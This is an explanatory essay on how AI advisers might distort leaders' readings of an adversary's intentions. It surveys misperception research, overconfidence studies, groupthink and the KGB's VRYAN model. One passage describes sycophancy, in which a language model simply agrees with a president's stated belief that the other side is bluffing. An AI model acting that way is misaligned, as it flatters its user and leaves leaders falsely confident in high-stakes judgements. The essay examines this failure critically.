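# How AI advisers could distort leaders' reading of an adversary's intentions in a crisis

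## Judging an adversary's intentions, and where AI enters

In an international crisis, a government has to judge adversary intent, which is what an opposing government plans or is willing to do, as distinct from what its forces are able to do. Satellite photographs can show how many tanks stand near a border, but not whether the government that sent the tanks wants to invade or only to frighten its neighbour into a concession. Leaders have often misjudged intent, and some of their misjudgements contributed to wars.

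Governments now use artificial intelligence to help judge an adversary's intentions. An AI decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends options while a person makes the decision. Some of these systems use large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and reason in words. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) distinguishes decision support from automated self-defence, in which a machine could itself begin hostilities, for example by striking back at a cyber attack. With decision support, a person still decides, so the danger is that this person will come to hold false beliefs about the adversary.

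### Why intent is hard to read

Only a handful of people in any government know its plans for using force, and they have reasons to hide them. The political scientist Sebastian Rosato describes the problem in International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). A government that plans aggression may act peacefully so that its target relaxes, while a government that wants peace may act tough to deter aggressors. Each side knows the other has these incentives, so even honest statements are hard to believe. Intentions also change when a new leader takes over or the current one reconsiders, so a correct reading can be out of date within months. Weapons are weak evidence of intentions too. At the World Disarmament Conference of 1932, governments could not tell offensive arms from defensive ones.

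Rosato concludes that great powers can never be confident of one another's peaceful intentions. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) published a reply, *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* One well-known objection to the claim is that any government can promise peace, but one bent on expansion should be less willing to pull out of a foreign war or join an organisation that restricts it. Such actions are called costly signals. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) tested whether observers reason this way, using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on British views of Nazi Germany and on the Carter and Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union. Yarhi-Milo found that leaders often passed over costly signals and relied on vivid impressions, such as how an opposing leader had come across in person. She studied long-term aims and did not ask whether the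 readings were correct, but her cases suggest that useful evidence about intent can exist and go unused. A crisis also leaves less time for costly signals to build up.

In a crisis, leaders can see troop movements, but these are ambiguous. In October 1973, CIA analysts knew that Egypt and Syria were mobilising, but they took this for training or a precaution against an Israeli attack until the Yom Kippur War began. Jack Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher, recounts this in an essay that Bruce (2016) introduced in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*.

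Another CIA veteran, Heuer (1999), explains the problem in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* using what he calls diagnosticity, or how well a piece of evidence distinguishes one explanation from another. A doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but can hardly tell which illness it is. Many of the standard warning signs of attack are similarly ambiguous, because a bluffing government produces them too.

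Suppose an analyst starts with a 10 per cent estimate of the chance of attack, and that governments mass troops at the border in 90 per cent of cases where they are planning to attack and 60 per cent of cases where they are bluffing or training. On seeing the troops, the analyst should raise the estimate only to about 14 per cent (0.09 divided by 0.63). If governments that were bluffing or training massed troops just 5 per cent of the time, the same sighting should raise it to 67 per cent. The size of the increase depends on the ratio between the two rates, which the analyst has to judge from beliefs about how this particular opponent behaves, because a photograph of the troops doesn't show it.

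### Two opposite errors

A leader can mistakenly see an adversary as hostile or fail to recognize real hostility. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) describes how each error can lead to war.

When two states exaggerate each other's hostility, each relies on threats to protect itself and neglects conciliation. Each takes the other's threats as proof of bad intent and answers in kind, so quarrels they could have settled harden into conflict. Jervis calls this process the spiral model and associates it with the First World War. When a state that wants peace fails to recognize real hostility, it offers compromises to an aggressor, which takes them for weakness and pushes on in the belief that nobody will fight. Deterrence theory addresses this danger, with the Second World War as its main example. Jervis warns that neither war fits its model well. He thinks Britain and France would have had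 to fight Hitler even if they had understood him perfectly, and he doubts that the misread intentions of July 1914 were decisive.

He judges that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, as some Soviet officials seem to have done in the war scare of 1983. But leaders can make both errors in one episode. When American troops advanced towards the Yalu River in 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he believed the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders, still sure that they had given no cause for alarm, attributed this to unremitting Chinese hostility.

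The remedies conflict, because the firmness that stops an aggressor can provoke a frightened state. An adviser, human or machine, that is simply more suspicious will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and may be no more accurate overall. Jervis advises leaders to look for policies that will not fail disastrously if they have misread the opponent. Leaders will do this only if they know how unsure they should be of their reading.

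### Names for the ways judgement fails

*Mirror-imaging* is assuming that an adversary reasons and values things the same way as oneself. In 1962, American analysts judged that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear weapons in Cuba. They later learned that Khrushchev thought defying American warnings was less dangerous to his hold on power than rejecting his military's demands over the American nuclear lead. Expertise is only a partial defence against mirror-imaging. Davis points out that many of these analysts had spent years studying how Soviet leaders behaved, but where their knowledge ran out, they relied on what would have made sense to an American-trained rationalist.

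*Overconfidence* is being surer of one's judgements than their accuracy warrants. An adviser who says a blockade is certainly a bluff is overconfident if the adviser's "certain" calls come true only seven times in ten. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If a well-calibrated adviser puts the chance of attack at 20 per cent in each of ten standoffs, about two should end in attack. A single crisis cannot show whether someone is well calibrated. As Jervis notes, if a person expects something to happen nine times out of ten and it fails to happen once, the judgement may still have been sound. Calibration is also only part of accuracy. An adviser who said 20 per cent every time, whatever the evidence, could be perfectly calibrated and still not help a leader tell the two attacks from the eight bluffs.

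*Groupthink* is a group's drift towards agreement that stops it from examining doubts and alternatives. For example, several ministers in a cabinet may privately doubt that the adversary is bluffing, but each keeps quiet because the others look sure. Davis thought that critics blamed groupthink too often. The failures he knew mostly involved large numbers of argumentative analysts from different offices, and at least a thousand people contributed in some way to the mistaken Cuba estimate of 1962. He put more blame on deference to senior experts and on colleagues who defended the prevailing view of their own part of the subject.

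*Intentionality bias* is the tendency to read a harmful event as deliberate when it may have been an accident. For example, if a patrol boat's steering fails and it rams a ferry, the government across the strait might conclude that someone ordered the collision. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, expect AI to add to this bias. If leaders know that the adversary uses AI, they will probably assume that the system's designers intended a reckless move, even though a malfunction could have caused it.

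Other terms describe errors in how people respond to a machine's advice. *Automation bias* is following that advice when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. For example, a duty officer might accept a warning of imminent attack even though photographs on the desk show the trucks driving away. Erskine and Miller use the term more broadly, for the tendency to trust and follow computer output, but this includes cases where the machine is right and following it is not an error. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. A general who saw the system raise one false alarm last year might dismiss a true one now.

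*Sycophancy* is an AI model's tendency to agree with the views its user has shown. For example, a president might tell a model that the other side is surely bluffing and ask for an assessment, and the model might agree that it is a bluff. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list sycophancy among the ways military systems could fail in *AI Decision Support Systems*. Human advisers do something similar. Davis recalls that the drafters of the 1962 estimate knew President Kennedy would welcome a conclusion that played down the threat, and Davis believed such knowledge could sway analysts without their noticing.

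*Correlated error* means mistakes that several advisers share because they rely on the same data, methods or assumptions. In 1973, American and Israeli intelligence both believed that Egypt would not fight until it had rebuilt its air force, a belief that Egypt's deception campaign encouraged. Their agreement looked like confirmation, but both had accepted the same false premise. Ministries that all consult one language model could likewise mistake a shared error for confirmation.

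### From raw report to decision

Judging an adversary's intent starts with raw reports, such as intercepted messages, satellite images and diplomats' cables. Analysts choose which reports to take seriously and work out what they mean, which requires some idea of how the opponent thinks. Often this idea stays in their heads as what Davis calls a mind-set, the expert's picture of how a given government usually operates. If someone sets it out in a written profile or a computer program, it becomes an adversary model, a representation of how an opponent thinks and will react. Advisers take the resulting assessment and a set of options to the leader, who decides.

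A judgement of an adversary's intentions can change each time it is passed on. Some months before the Berlin Wall fell, a CIA analyst drafted a paper arguing that the old obstacles to German reunification were no longer strong enough to keep the issue off the agenda. Colleagues each asked for small changes. By the time a senior reviewer had finished, the argument had almost vanished from the paper's key judgements, and readers had to search the rest of the text to find it. Leaders also interpret what they receive for themselves. Yarhi-Milo argues that intelligence agencies tend to rely on what they know best, the adversary's military inventory, whereas leaders find such material dull and trust their own encounters. A better estimate from analysts may therefore do little to change a leader's reading.

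AI can enter this path at four points. It can summarise the raw reports, in which case people further up are unlikely to weigh whatever the summary omits. Erskine and Miller note that AI already indirectly influences decisions about war through intelligence collection and analysis. AI can also estimate intent directly, by putting a probability on an attack or describing what the opponent wants. It can play the adversary, as the CIA's simulated foreign leaders do, and then the software itself serves as the adversary model. Finally, it can propose options and predict how the other side will respond to each. Every predicted response contains a judgement about intent, which a leader who sees only a ranked list of options may not notice.

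Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Their main example is targeting, where an officer receives a ranked list of targets with confidence levels. The argument also applies to judgments of intent, perhaps more strongly, because a foreign leader's thinking cannot be checked against another photograph, as a target sometimes can.

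### The comparison that matters

Human advisers also misread opponents, so finding that an AI system sometimes does so settles little. The question is whether AI advice makes a leader's reading of intent less accurate or less well calibrated than advice from people alone would. The comparison must keep the leader, the crisis, the underlying reports and the time available the same, and change only the advice. It should measure what the leader believes about the adversary, separately from whether the leader then chooses well.

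The Brier score is forecasting researchers' standard measure of how accurate probability estimates are. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over many cases, so lower scores are better. If no attack comes, a leader who put the chance of one at 90 per cent scores 0.81 on that case, and a leader who put it at 20 per cent scores 0.04.

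Researchers can get few such scores from past crises because, as Jervis observes, a state's intentions may be impossible to establish even afterwards with all the records open. Scholars still argue about what Germany wanted before 1914. Past crises are better suited to another test Jervis describes, of how reasonable a judgement was given what people knew at the time. To get scores, researchers need to invent crises and fix the adversary's true intentions in advance, but invented crises lack much of the fear and fatigue of real ones.

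Chivvis and Kavanagh held a workshop that comes close to the right setting. They gave technology and regional experts a scenario in which China blockades Taiwan, along with a hypothetical AI assistant that could suggest military moves and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and to weigh its suggestions against those of the people in the room. One participant likened its presence to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh thought afterwards that such an assistant could reduce groupthink by raising options the group had missed, or worsen it if everyone deferred to the machine. But they ran no parallel group without the assistant and did not score how accurately anyone read Beijing's intentions, so the workshop produced good hypotheses without testing them.

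No published study appears to have traced the whole process by which raw reports become a leader's belief about an adversary's intentions, both with and without AI, so the evidence for each step has to be gathered separately. AI advice can change the direction of a leader's reading only where it differs from what human advisers would have said. The result then depends on which of them is right and whether the leader follows the AI. Automation bias leads leaders to accept the AI's mistakes, while algorithm aversion leads them to reject its advice even when it identifies something the human advisers missed. Sycophancy does harm without any disagreement, by making leaders more confident in the view they already hold.

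## Studies of how people misjudge intentions without AI

An AI adviser's effect would depend on which habits already mislead the people it works with when they read adversaries, and how badly. Political scientists and psychologists have used archives, surveys and experiments to study these habits. Only a few of the studies compare people's judgements with a known right answer. Most show that judgements change with something that should make little or no difference, such as whether an official describes the same outcome in lives lost or lives saved.

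### Expectations and evidence

Much of this research starts from Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Jervis argued that people fit new information to the picture of an adversary they already hold. He thought this could be reasonable, because an observer with no expectations could make nothing of ambiguous evidence, and scientists also keep a well-supported theory when one odd result turns up. But observers go wrong when they fail to notice that a report fits a rival explanation equally well. They count it as confirmation and grow surer with each new report, even though such reports don't favor either explanation.

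When the Soviet Union announced in 1956 that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, remarked that he would rather have those men on guard duty than making atomic bombs. Ole Holsti's 1962 study of Dulles found that he put friendlier Soviet behaviour down to weakness. Friendly acts therefore did nothing to change his view of the Soviet Union, which hostile acts confirmed.

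A numerical example shows the difference between a reasonable use of expectations and a faulty one. Suppose one minister puts the chance that a rival is planning aggression at 80 per cent, and another puts it at 20 per cent. The rival then pulls its troops out of a neighbouring country, which peaceful governments do twice as often as aggressive ones. The first minister should lower his estimate to 67 per cent and the second to 11 per cent. They still disagree, but neither has made a mistake. If the first minister instead decides that the withdrawal must be a trick because the rival is untrustworthy, he stays at 80 per cent. He has used his distrust twice, first to set his initial estimate and again to dismiss the evidence against it.

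Yarhi-Milo predicted that hawks, meaning leaders who already saw the adversary as hostile, would dismiss even reassuring actions that required real sacrifice as deception or as a product of the adversary's economic troubles. Leaders also have their own theories about which signs matter. One who believes that governments start wars to distract their citizens will read riots in the adversary's capital as a warning, while a colleague without that theory will ignore them. Her archival cases fitted this account better than the two rival accounts she tested, in which observers rely on actions that require sacrifice from the adversary or on its military capabilities. Intelligence agencies, by contrast, inferred the adversary's intentions from counts of its weapons.

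*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports an experiment on how serving members of the Israeli parliament respond to two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can tie their own hands, for instance with a public threat that would be humiliating to abandon, or sink costs by paying for something up front, such as a mobilisation. Both kinds of signal changed the politicians' estimates of an adversary's resolve, meaning its willingness to accept losses rather than back down. How credible they found the signals depended on their general outlook on foreign policy and not on their military or political experience.

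The two findings may be compatible. A survey describes the signal to politicians in a short text, whereas a leader in office has to notice it among diplomatic cables and memories of recent summits. Politicians may therefore understand costly signals but still overlook them in office. If so, an adviser could help just by pointing out the overlooked signal, although a determined hawk might still explain it away.

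### When both sides are afraid

Expectations also drive the spiral of mutual fear. Jervis's 1976 account of it begins with the security dilemma, in which most of what a state does to protect itself, such as buying missiles or fortifying an island, makes its neighbour less safe. Leaders overlook this because they know their own aims are defensive and assume the neighbour knows it too. If the neighbour objects, they conclude that it must have aggressive plans. The neighbour reasons the same way about them.

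In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) tested whether imagining the other side's view could remedy each side's failure to see how it looks from outside. They ran matched survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics and found the kind of thinking Jervis described in both countries, with more of it among the Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people preferred, but it often made them favour escalation over cooperation.

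One possible explanation is that people who imagine a rival's fears also imagine what a frightened rival might do, and want to be ready for it. Whatever the reason, an adviser whose job is to explain how the adversary sees things could give a leader both a more accurate picture and a stronger wish to strike first.

Lack of time seems to push people the same way. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that quick, intuitive judgement favours retaliation and standing firm, while slower thought favours diplomacy. Their evidence is an experiment that put participants under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of texts by American foreign-policy officials of the Cold War, and a case study of Ronald Reagan. The finding suggests that hurried leaders will mistake a frightened state for an aggressor more often than they would with more time. It does not show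 that they are wrong more often overall, because firmness is sometimes the right response.

### Mirror-imaging and its opposite

An analyst who begins a sentence with "If I were running the Indian government" is mirror-imaging. Heuer accepts that analysts sometimes have nothing better to go on, but he wants them to notice when this is the case.

His examples concern nuclear weapons. In 1977 American intelligence had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many officials, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed the evidence, reasoning that South Africa had no enemy on whom it could usefully drop a bomb. In 1998 India surprised Washington by testing nuclear weapons, and Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure, blamed an assumption that everybody thinks like Americans. In both cases the analysts considered only the purposes Americans would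 have for a nuclear weapon.

These cases were selected after things had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often mirror-imaging misleads. Analysts may regularly use the same shortcut and be right, because governments share many motives. To measure the error, researchers need to know what the other party really thinks, but they cannot survey a foreign leader's inner circle.

Researchers can poll the leader's own citizens, though. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) draws on seven paired surveys of 4,852 American foreign-policy professionals and 13,687 members of the public between 2004 and 2024. The professionals thought the public was more isolationist than it was. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues found that this error came mostly from stereotypes about the public and less from projection, the professionals' assumption that others shared their own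 views.

A country's own voters differ from a foreign adversary, and a professional has far more contact with them. Still, the result suggests that mirror-imaging is not the only way to misjudge how others think. An analyst who has learned never to assume that Iranians think like Americans may fall back on a caricature of how Iranians think. An adversary model built to be as foreign as possible could also replace mirror-imaging with caricature.

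### How sure officials are

Friedman has produced the largest public body of evidence on overconfidence among national security officials. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), he surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges in North America and Europe. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and made 63,130 judgements about whether statements were true. Most statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

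Statements that the officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. When they put the chance at 0 or 100 per cent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Some officials answered in words instead of numbers, and the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 per cent of the time. The officials were even more overconfident in their forecasts, though the forecasting questions may have been harder.

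The officials' average Brier score was 0.280. Someone who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have scored 0.250, and 68 per cent of the officials did worse than that. The statements they thought more likely did tend to be true more often, so they had some relevant knowledge, but their excess certainty cancelled out its benefit. For statements that are true 57 per cent of the time, a person who answers 57 per cent can expect to score about 0.245, while one who answers 90 per cent can expect about 0.354. Friedman calculates that 96 per cent of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain of every answer.

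The officials also leaned towards believing whatever the question proposed. Friedman randomly gave each official one of two opposite versions of a question, such as whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, or Boko Haram more than ISIS. The average probabilities for the two versions should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 questions they added up to 110. A leader who asks "Are they about to attack?" may therefore get a higher estimate than one who asks what the adversary is most likely to be doing.

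Earlier studies of working analysts reached different conclusions. Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them underconfident, meaning that events the analysts called likely happened even more often than they had said. Miller found that 199 judgements in American intelligence estimates on nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first and improved over time, while Stastny and Lehner found both errors in 99 American forecasts. Friedman reviews all three studies and attributes the disagreement to small, narrow samples. The Canadian forecasts also differ in kind from the judgements in Friedman's own study. They came from an office whose job was to make them, whereas the officials he surveyed answered quickly and alone, and he describes his results as a measure of intuition.

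The choice of questions may also have exaggerated the officials' overconfidence. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting showed in 1991 that overconfidence on general-knowledge quizzes almost disappeared when they drew the questions at random from a natural set, such as all large German cities, instead of choosing them by hand. Quiz writers like questions with surprising answers. Friedman used more than 250 questions and found the same pattern in virtually every subset, so a few trick questions probably don't explain his result, but he did not draw his questions at random either. The gap between 90 and 57 per cent is best read as strong evidence that officials are overconfident, but weaker evidence of how overconfident they would be in office.

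Friedman reduced this bias by giving some officials a page about how overconfident their predecessors had been, which took two minutes to read on average. They scored 0.274, against 0.291 for officials who had not seen it (lower is better), and nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. Their score was still worse than if they had answered "50 per cent" to every question. He tested them straight after they had read the page, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

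### Why certainty outruns knowledge

*The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott, 2026) reviews the psychology behind such results. People find it easier to think of reasons why they are right than reasons why they are wrong. They also need prompt and frequent feedback to learn how far to trust their own judgement. Weather forecasters get this feedback every day and are good at predicting tomorrow's rain, but they are worse at predicting hurricanes, which are rare. A leader may face a handful of nuclear crises in a career, or none, and can dismiss each misjudgement as a special case.

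More information does not necessarily improve judgment. Heuer recounts an experiment in which eight experienced racing handicappers predicted the results of past races, first with five pieces of information about each horse and then with ten, twenty and forty. With five, their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. As they received more, their accuracy stayed about the same on average while their confidence rose steadily. This is a reason to doubt that giving leaders more reports, faster, will help them, though a study of eight handicappers is weak evidence about how cabinets make judgments.

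McDermott emphasizes the *illusion of validity*, the tendency to trust a prediction because the evidence for it makes a coherent story. She cites a study by Scott Plous in which people thought a nuclear war arising from a conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union was more likely than a nuclear war from any cause. The first cannot be more likely, since the second includes it. The more specific version explained how the war would begin, and people judged it more probable because that story was easy to follow. Each detail that fits likewise gives undeserved credibility to an account of what an adversary is planning.

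Meetings between leaders can also produce the illusion. In late 2025 President Trump said that Chinese military exercises around Taiwan did not worry him, and cited his great relationship with President Xi. McDermott considers this a classic case of a leader trusting personal contact over other evidence. The remark shows where Trump's confidence came from, but it doesn't show that he was wrong, since exercises are often not preparation for an attack.

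McDermott connects these habits to how people explain behaviour. We tend to put our own actions down to circumstances and other people's to their character, so a leader who moved troops because he had to will assume his opponent moved troops because he is aggressive. This is one source of intentionality bias. Overconfidence then affects how leaders respond. In experimental war games she reviews, the more overconfident players were more likely to attack because they expected to win.

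### Putting the judgement to a group

Leaders seldom judge an adversary alone, and their advisers might catch their mistakes. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested this in three large experiments, each on a bias that could make a government more warlike. Participants either decided alone, discussed the problem as equals in an online chatroom and reached a joint decision, or joined a chatroom group in which advisers gave their views and a designated leader made the final decision.

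The loss-framing task was a choice between responses to an epidemic. In the version that Tversky and Kahneman made famous in 1981, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, while the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. When told that the first programme would save 200 people, 72 per cent of respondents chose it. Only 22 per cent chose it when told that 400 people would die, although the outcomes were identical. In foreign policy, the bias means that leaders who see themselves as losing ground will accept gambles they would otherwise refuse.

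To test for intentionality bias, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues asked participants to read about a harmful military event and judge whether the other side had intended it. They varied the number of deaths it caused. The last task measured *reactive devaluation*, which is thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Participants assessed the same proposal attributed to different authors.

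Both individuals and groups showed all three biases. Neither discussion among equals nor a leader with advisers significantly reduced any of them. Groups with more varied members were about as biased as uniform ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

The three tasks bear on adversary intent to different degrees. The loss-framing task, which describes an epidemic, tests appetite for risk rather than the reading of intentions. It is also the only task whose two versions are logically identical, so any difference in responses must be an error. In the other two tasks, some of what looks like bias could be sensible inference, because an adversary's name on a proposal is some evidence that the terms favour the adversary, and a deadly incident is perhaps a little more likely to be deliberate than a harmless one. The finding that biases were "not significantly reduced" in groups also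 leaves room for a modest benefit, because each group yields only one decision, which makes the group estimates less precise. The experiments do show that discussing a problem does not reliably remove such biases. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, have since repeated all three tasks with language models in place of people.

*Diplomacy by Committee*, by Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues (2024), comes closer to the situation of a cabinet in a crisis. In a large experiment comparing groups with individuals, participants estimated an adversary's resolve, received new information and could then revise their estimates. Groups started with significantly higher estimates than individuals did and revised them less. The researchers conclude that in small groups, first impressions may matter more than any later signal, costly or not.

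Greater resistance to new information is sometimes justified. If five advisers each bring separate knowledge, their joint estimate deserves more trust than one person's, and a single new report should change it less. But if all five have read the same briefing, their agreement adds almost nothing, and they should revise their estimate as readily as one person would. People in a meeting easily mistake this kind of agreement for the agreement of independent sources. The group may then make up its mind about an adversary on the first day of a crisis and give too little weight to an attempt to signal restraint on the third.

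Discussion does help in some conditions. In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon had small groups judge the truth of politically relevant statements. Communication made the groups more accurate on statements that individuals tended to get wrong, but less accurate on those that individuals tended to get right. A leader who doesn't know whether individuals tend to get a question right or wrong therefore can't tell whether more discussion will help.

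The mix of advisers in a group also matters. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) studied 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988 and estimated how hawkish each of the 1,134 participants was. The more that hawks dominated a discussion, the more likely the president was to choose a confrontational policy, even after allowing for the president's own leanings. Presidents may have invited hawks when they were already inclined to act, so the records cannot show how much the advice itself changed their decisions. But the findings make it unlikely that advisers had no influence.

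### Groupthink and its tests

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis offered the best-known explanation of why capable advisers make bad decisions as a group. He compared American decisions that had ended badly, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 and the escalation in Vietnam, with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

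Janis thought the main cause of groupthink was cohesion, meaning that members valued belonging to the group and did not want to spoil its harmony. He thought cohesion became dangerous when other conditions were also present: the group was cut off from outside opinion, its members had similar backgrounds, its leader made his preference known early, it had no set procedure for weighing options, and it was under stress with little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's.

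Irving Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, take their own morality for granted, explain away warnings and hold a stereotyped view of the enemy as too evil to negotiate with or too weak to matter. They keep their doubts to themselves, mistake silence for agreement and press dissenters to conform, while some appoint themselves "mindguards" who shield the leader from unwelcome information. The stereotyped view of the enemy connects the theory to judgments of an adversary's intentions, because a group that has stopped examining its picture of the opponent will also stop noticing evidence against it.

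Later tests supported parts of Janis's theory. Philip Tetlock (1979) analysed public statements by the leaders whose decisions Janis had described. In the supposed cases of groupthink, they reasoned more simply and spoke more warmly of their own side, as the theory predicts, but they were no more negative about their opponents. Matie Flowers (1977) told the leaders of student teams either to push their own solution early or to invite everyone's views. Teams whose leaders invited views proposed more solutions and brought up more of the available facts. Whether the members were friends or strangers made no difference.

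Other tests have also cast doubt on the role of cohesion. Tetlock and colleagues (1992) rated a larger set of historical cases and found that groupthink was associated with faulty structure and procedure, but not with cohesion or outside threat. James Esser's 1998 review of 25 years of research also found little support for the central role that Janis gave cohesion. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller objected in 1993 that much of the favourable evidence came from famous fiascos, where a researcher who knows the outcome can easily find symptoms of groupthink. Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam in 1998 using newly released records, and thought that political calculation had guided Kennedy and Johnson more than any wish for harmony.

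The best-supported claim is a narrower one, that a leader who announces a view early, in a group with no procedure for challenging it, will hear fewer facts and alternatives. Having a dissenter in the group is not enough to prevent this. McDermott writes that Secretary of State Cyrus Vance opposed the 1980 attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran, and that President Carter grew so frustrated with him that he held the decisive meetings when Vance could not attend.

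The experiments by Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues suggest that a group can judge badly without groupthink. If every member arrives with the same bias, the group can discuss the matter freely and still get it wrong. The experiments do not test Janis's theory of groupthink, because strangers in a chatroom have no shared history to protect and no careers at stake.

### From survey respondents to leaders

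Flowers studied students. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues studied members of the public, and Friedman studied officials of about a colonel's rank. None of them studied a president in a crisis. Critics have long objected that people who reach high office differ from everyone else, either because experience changes them or because politics selects for certain kinds of people.

Findings about ordinary citizens apply to leaders better than the objection suggests. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer 2022) collected 162 pairs of results from experiments that gave the same treatment to political elites and ordinary citizens. It concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups decide. Many of the gaps in their political attitudes came from basic demographic differences, not from expertise. Friedman also gave 775 ordinary respondents a survey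 that one cohort of officials had taken, and they were roughly as overconfident as the officials.

If a loss frame makes the public more willing to gamble, it probably does the same to ministers, but it is harder to say how large the effect would be in a real crisis. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, reran several well-known survey experiments with different amounts of background. They found no evidence that it mattered much whether a scenario was openly hypothetical, but adding detail made the effects smaller. Real crises are full of detail, so the short scenarios in most studies may exaggerate how far a single cue would sway a leader. However, fear and exhaustion, which no survey reproduces, could make leaders easier to sway.

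Senior officials rarely agree to take part in studies, and those who do may be unusual. Friedman largely avoided this problem because the colleges made his survey part of their teaching, and more than 90 per cent of most cohorts completed it. But his participants advise leaders or carry out their orders, and hardly any will ever make the final decision.

Nearly all the evidence on elites also comes from the United States and friendly countries. Friedman cannot say whether his results hold for states such as China, which send nobody to these colleges. McDermott expects leaders who rule personally, without strong institutions, to do worse because they pick advisers for loyalty and seldom hear that they are wrong. Her argument is plausible, but it rests on research about other people, since no experimenter has had access to such leaders or their inner circles.

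## Past crises in which intentions were misread

Historians can use the papers of leaders and their advisers to study leaders whom experimenters could not reach. The closest precedent for an AI adviser on intent is a computer model that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had built by the early 1980s to warn of conditions in which the United States might launch a surprise nuclear attack. The United States was not planning one, and historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared such an attack and whether the model had much to do with that fear.

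### The war scare

Relations between the superpowers worsened sharply after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. After taking office in 1981, Ronald Reagan expanded the American armed forces, and NATO prepared to put Pershing II nuclear missiles in West Germany at the end of 1983. Soviet planners thought the missiles had a range of 2,500 kilometres and would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. The missiles' actual range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from their planned bases. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

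NATO held Able Archer 83, its yearly rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, from 7 to 11 November 1983. Parts of the Soviet air force in East Germany and Poland went on alert. American officials later had to work out whether these units had been posturing, taking routine precautions or preparing for a war that Soviet leaders expected.

Most of what the public knows about the computer model comes from a secret study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). The Board, which advised the president from outside the intelligence agencies, read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The government released the study in 2015 with many passages blacked out.

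### How the VRYAN model worked

The KGB's VRYAN model was named after a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". According to the Board, the KGB developed it in the mid-1970s and began running it in 1979. KGB officials had told the Politburo, the small committee that ruled the Soviet Union, that they could no longer assess the balance with the United States without such a model.

Military and economic specialists built the model around a database of 40,000 weighted items. The Board never learned what the items were or how much each counted. Its sources reported that the builders had chosen the military, political and economic factors they thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

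The program used all this to calculate a single number, Soviet power as a percentage of total American power. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at a score of 60 and would have a comfortable margin at 70. They regarded 40 as the critical threshold. The Politburo is said to have received monthly reports based on the model. At first some KGB officials expected Soviet technology to raise the score, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45.

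If the score dropped below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. A partly blacked-out sentence in the study mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below that level. However, the Board found no sign that anyone had linked the model to military plans, or that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on its results.

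The score measured strength, and the KGB inferred intent from it by assuming that the United States might be inclined to attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. On that assumption, every fall in the score meant a greater danger of attack.

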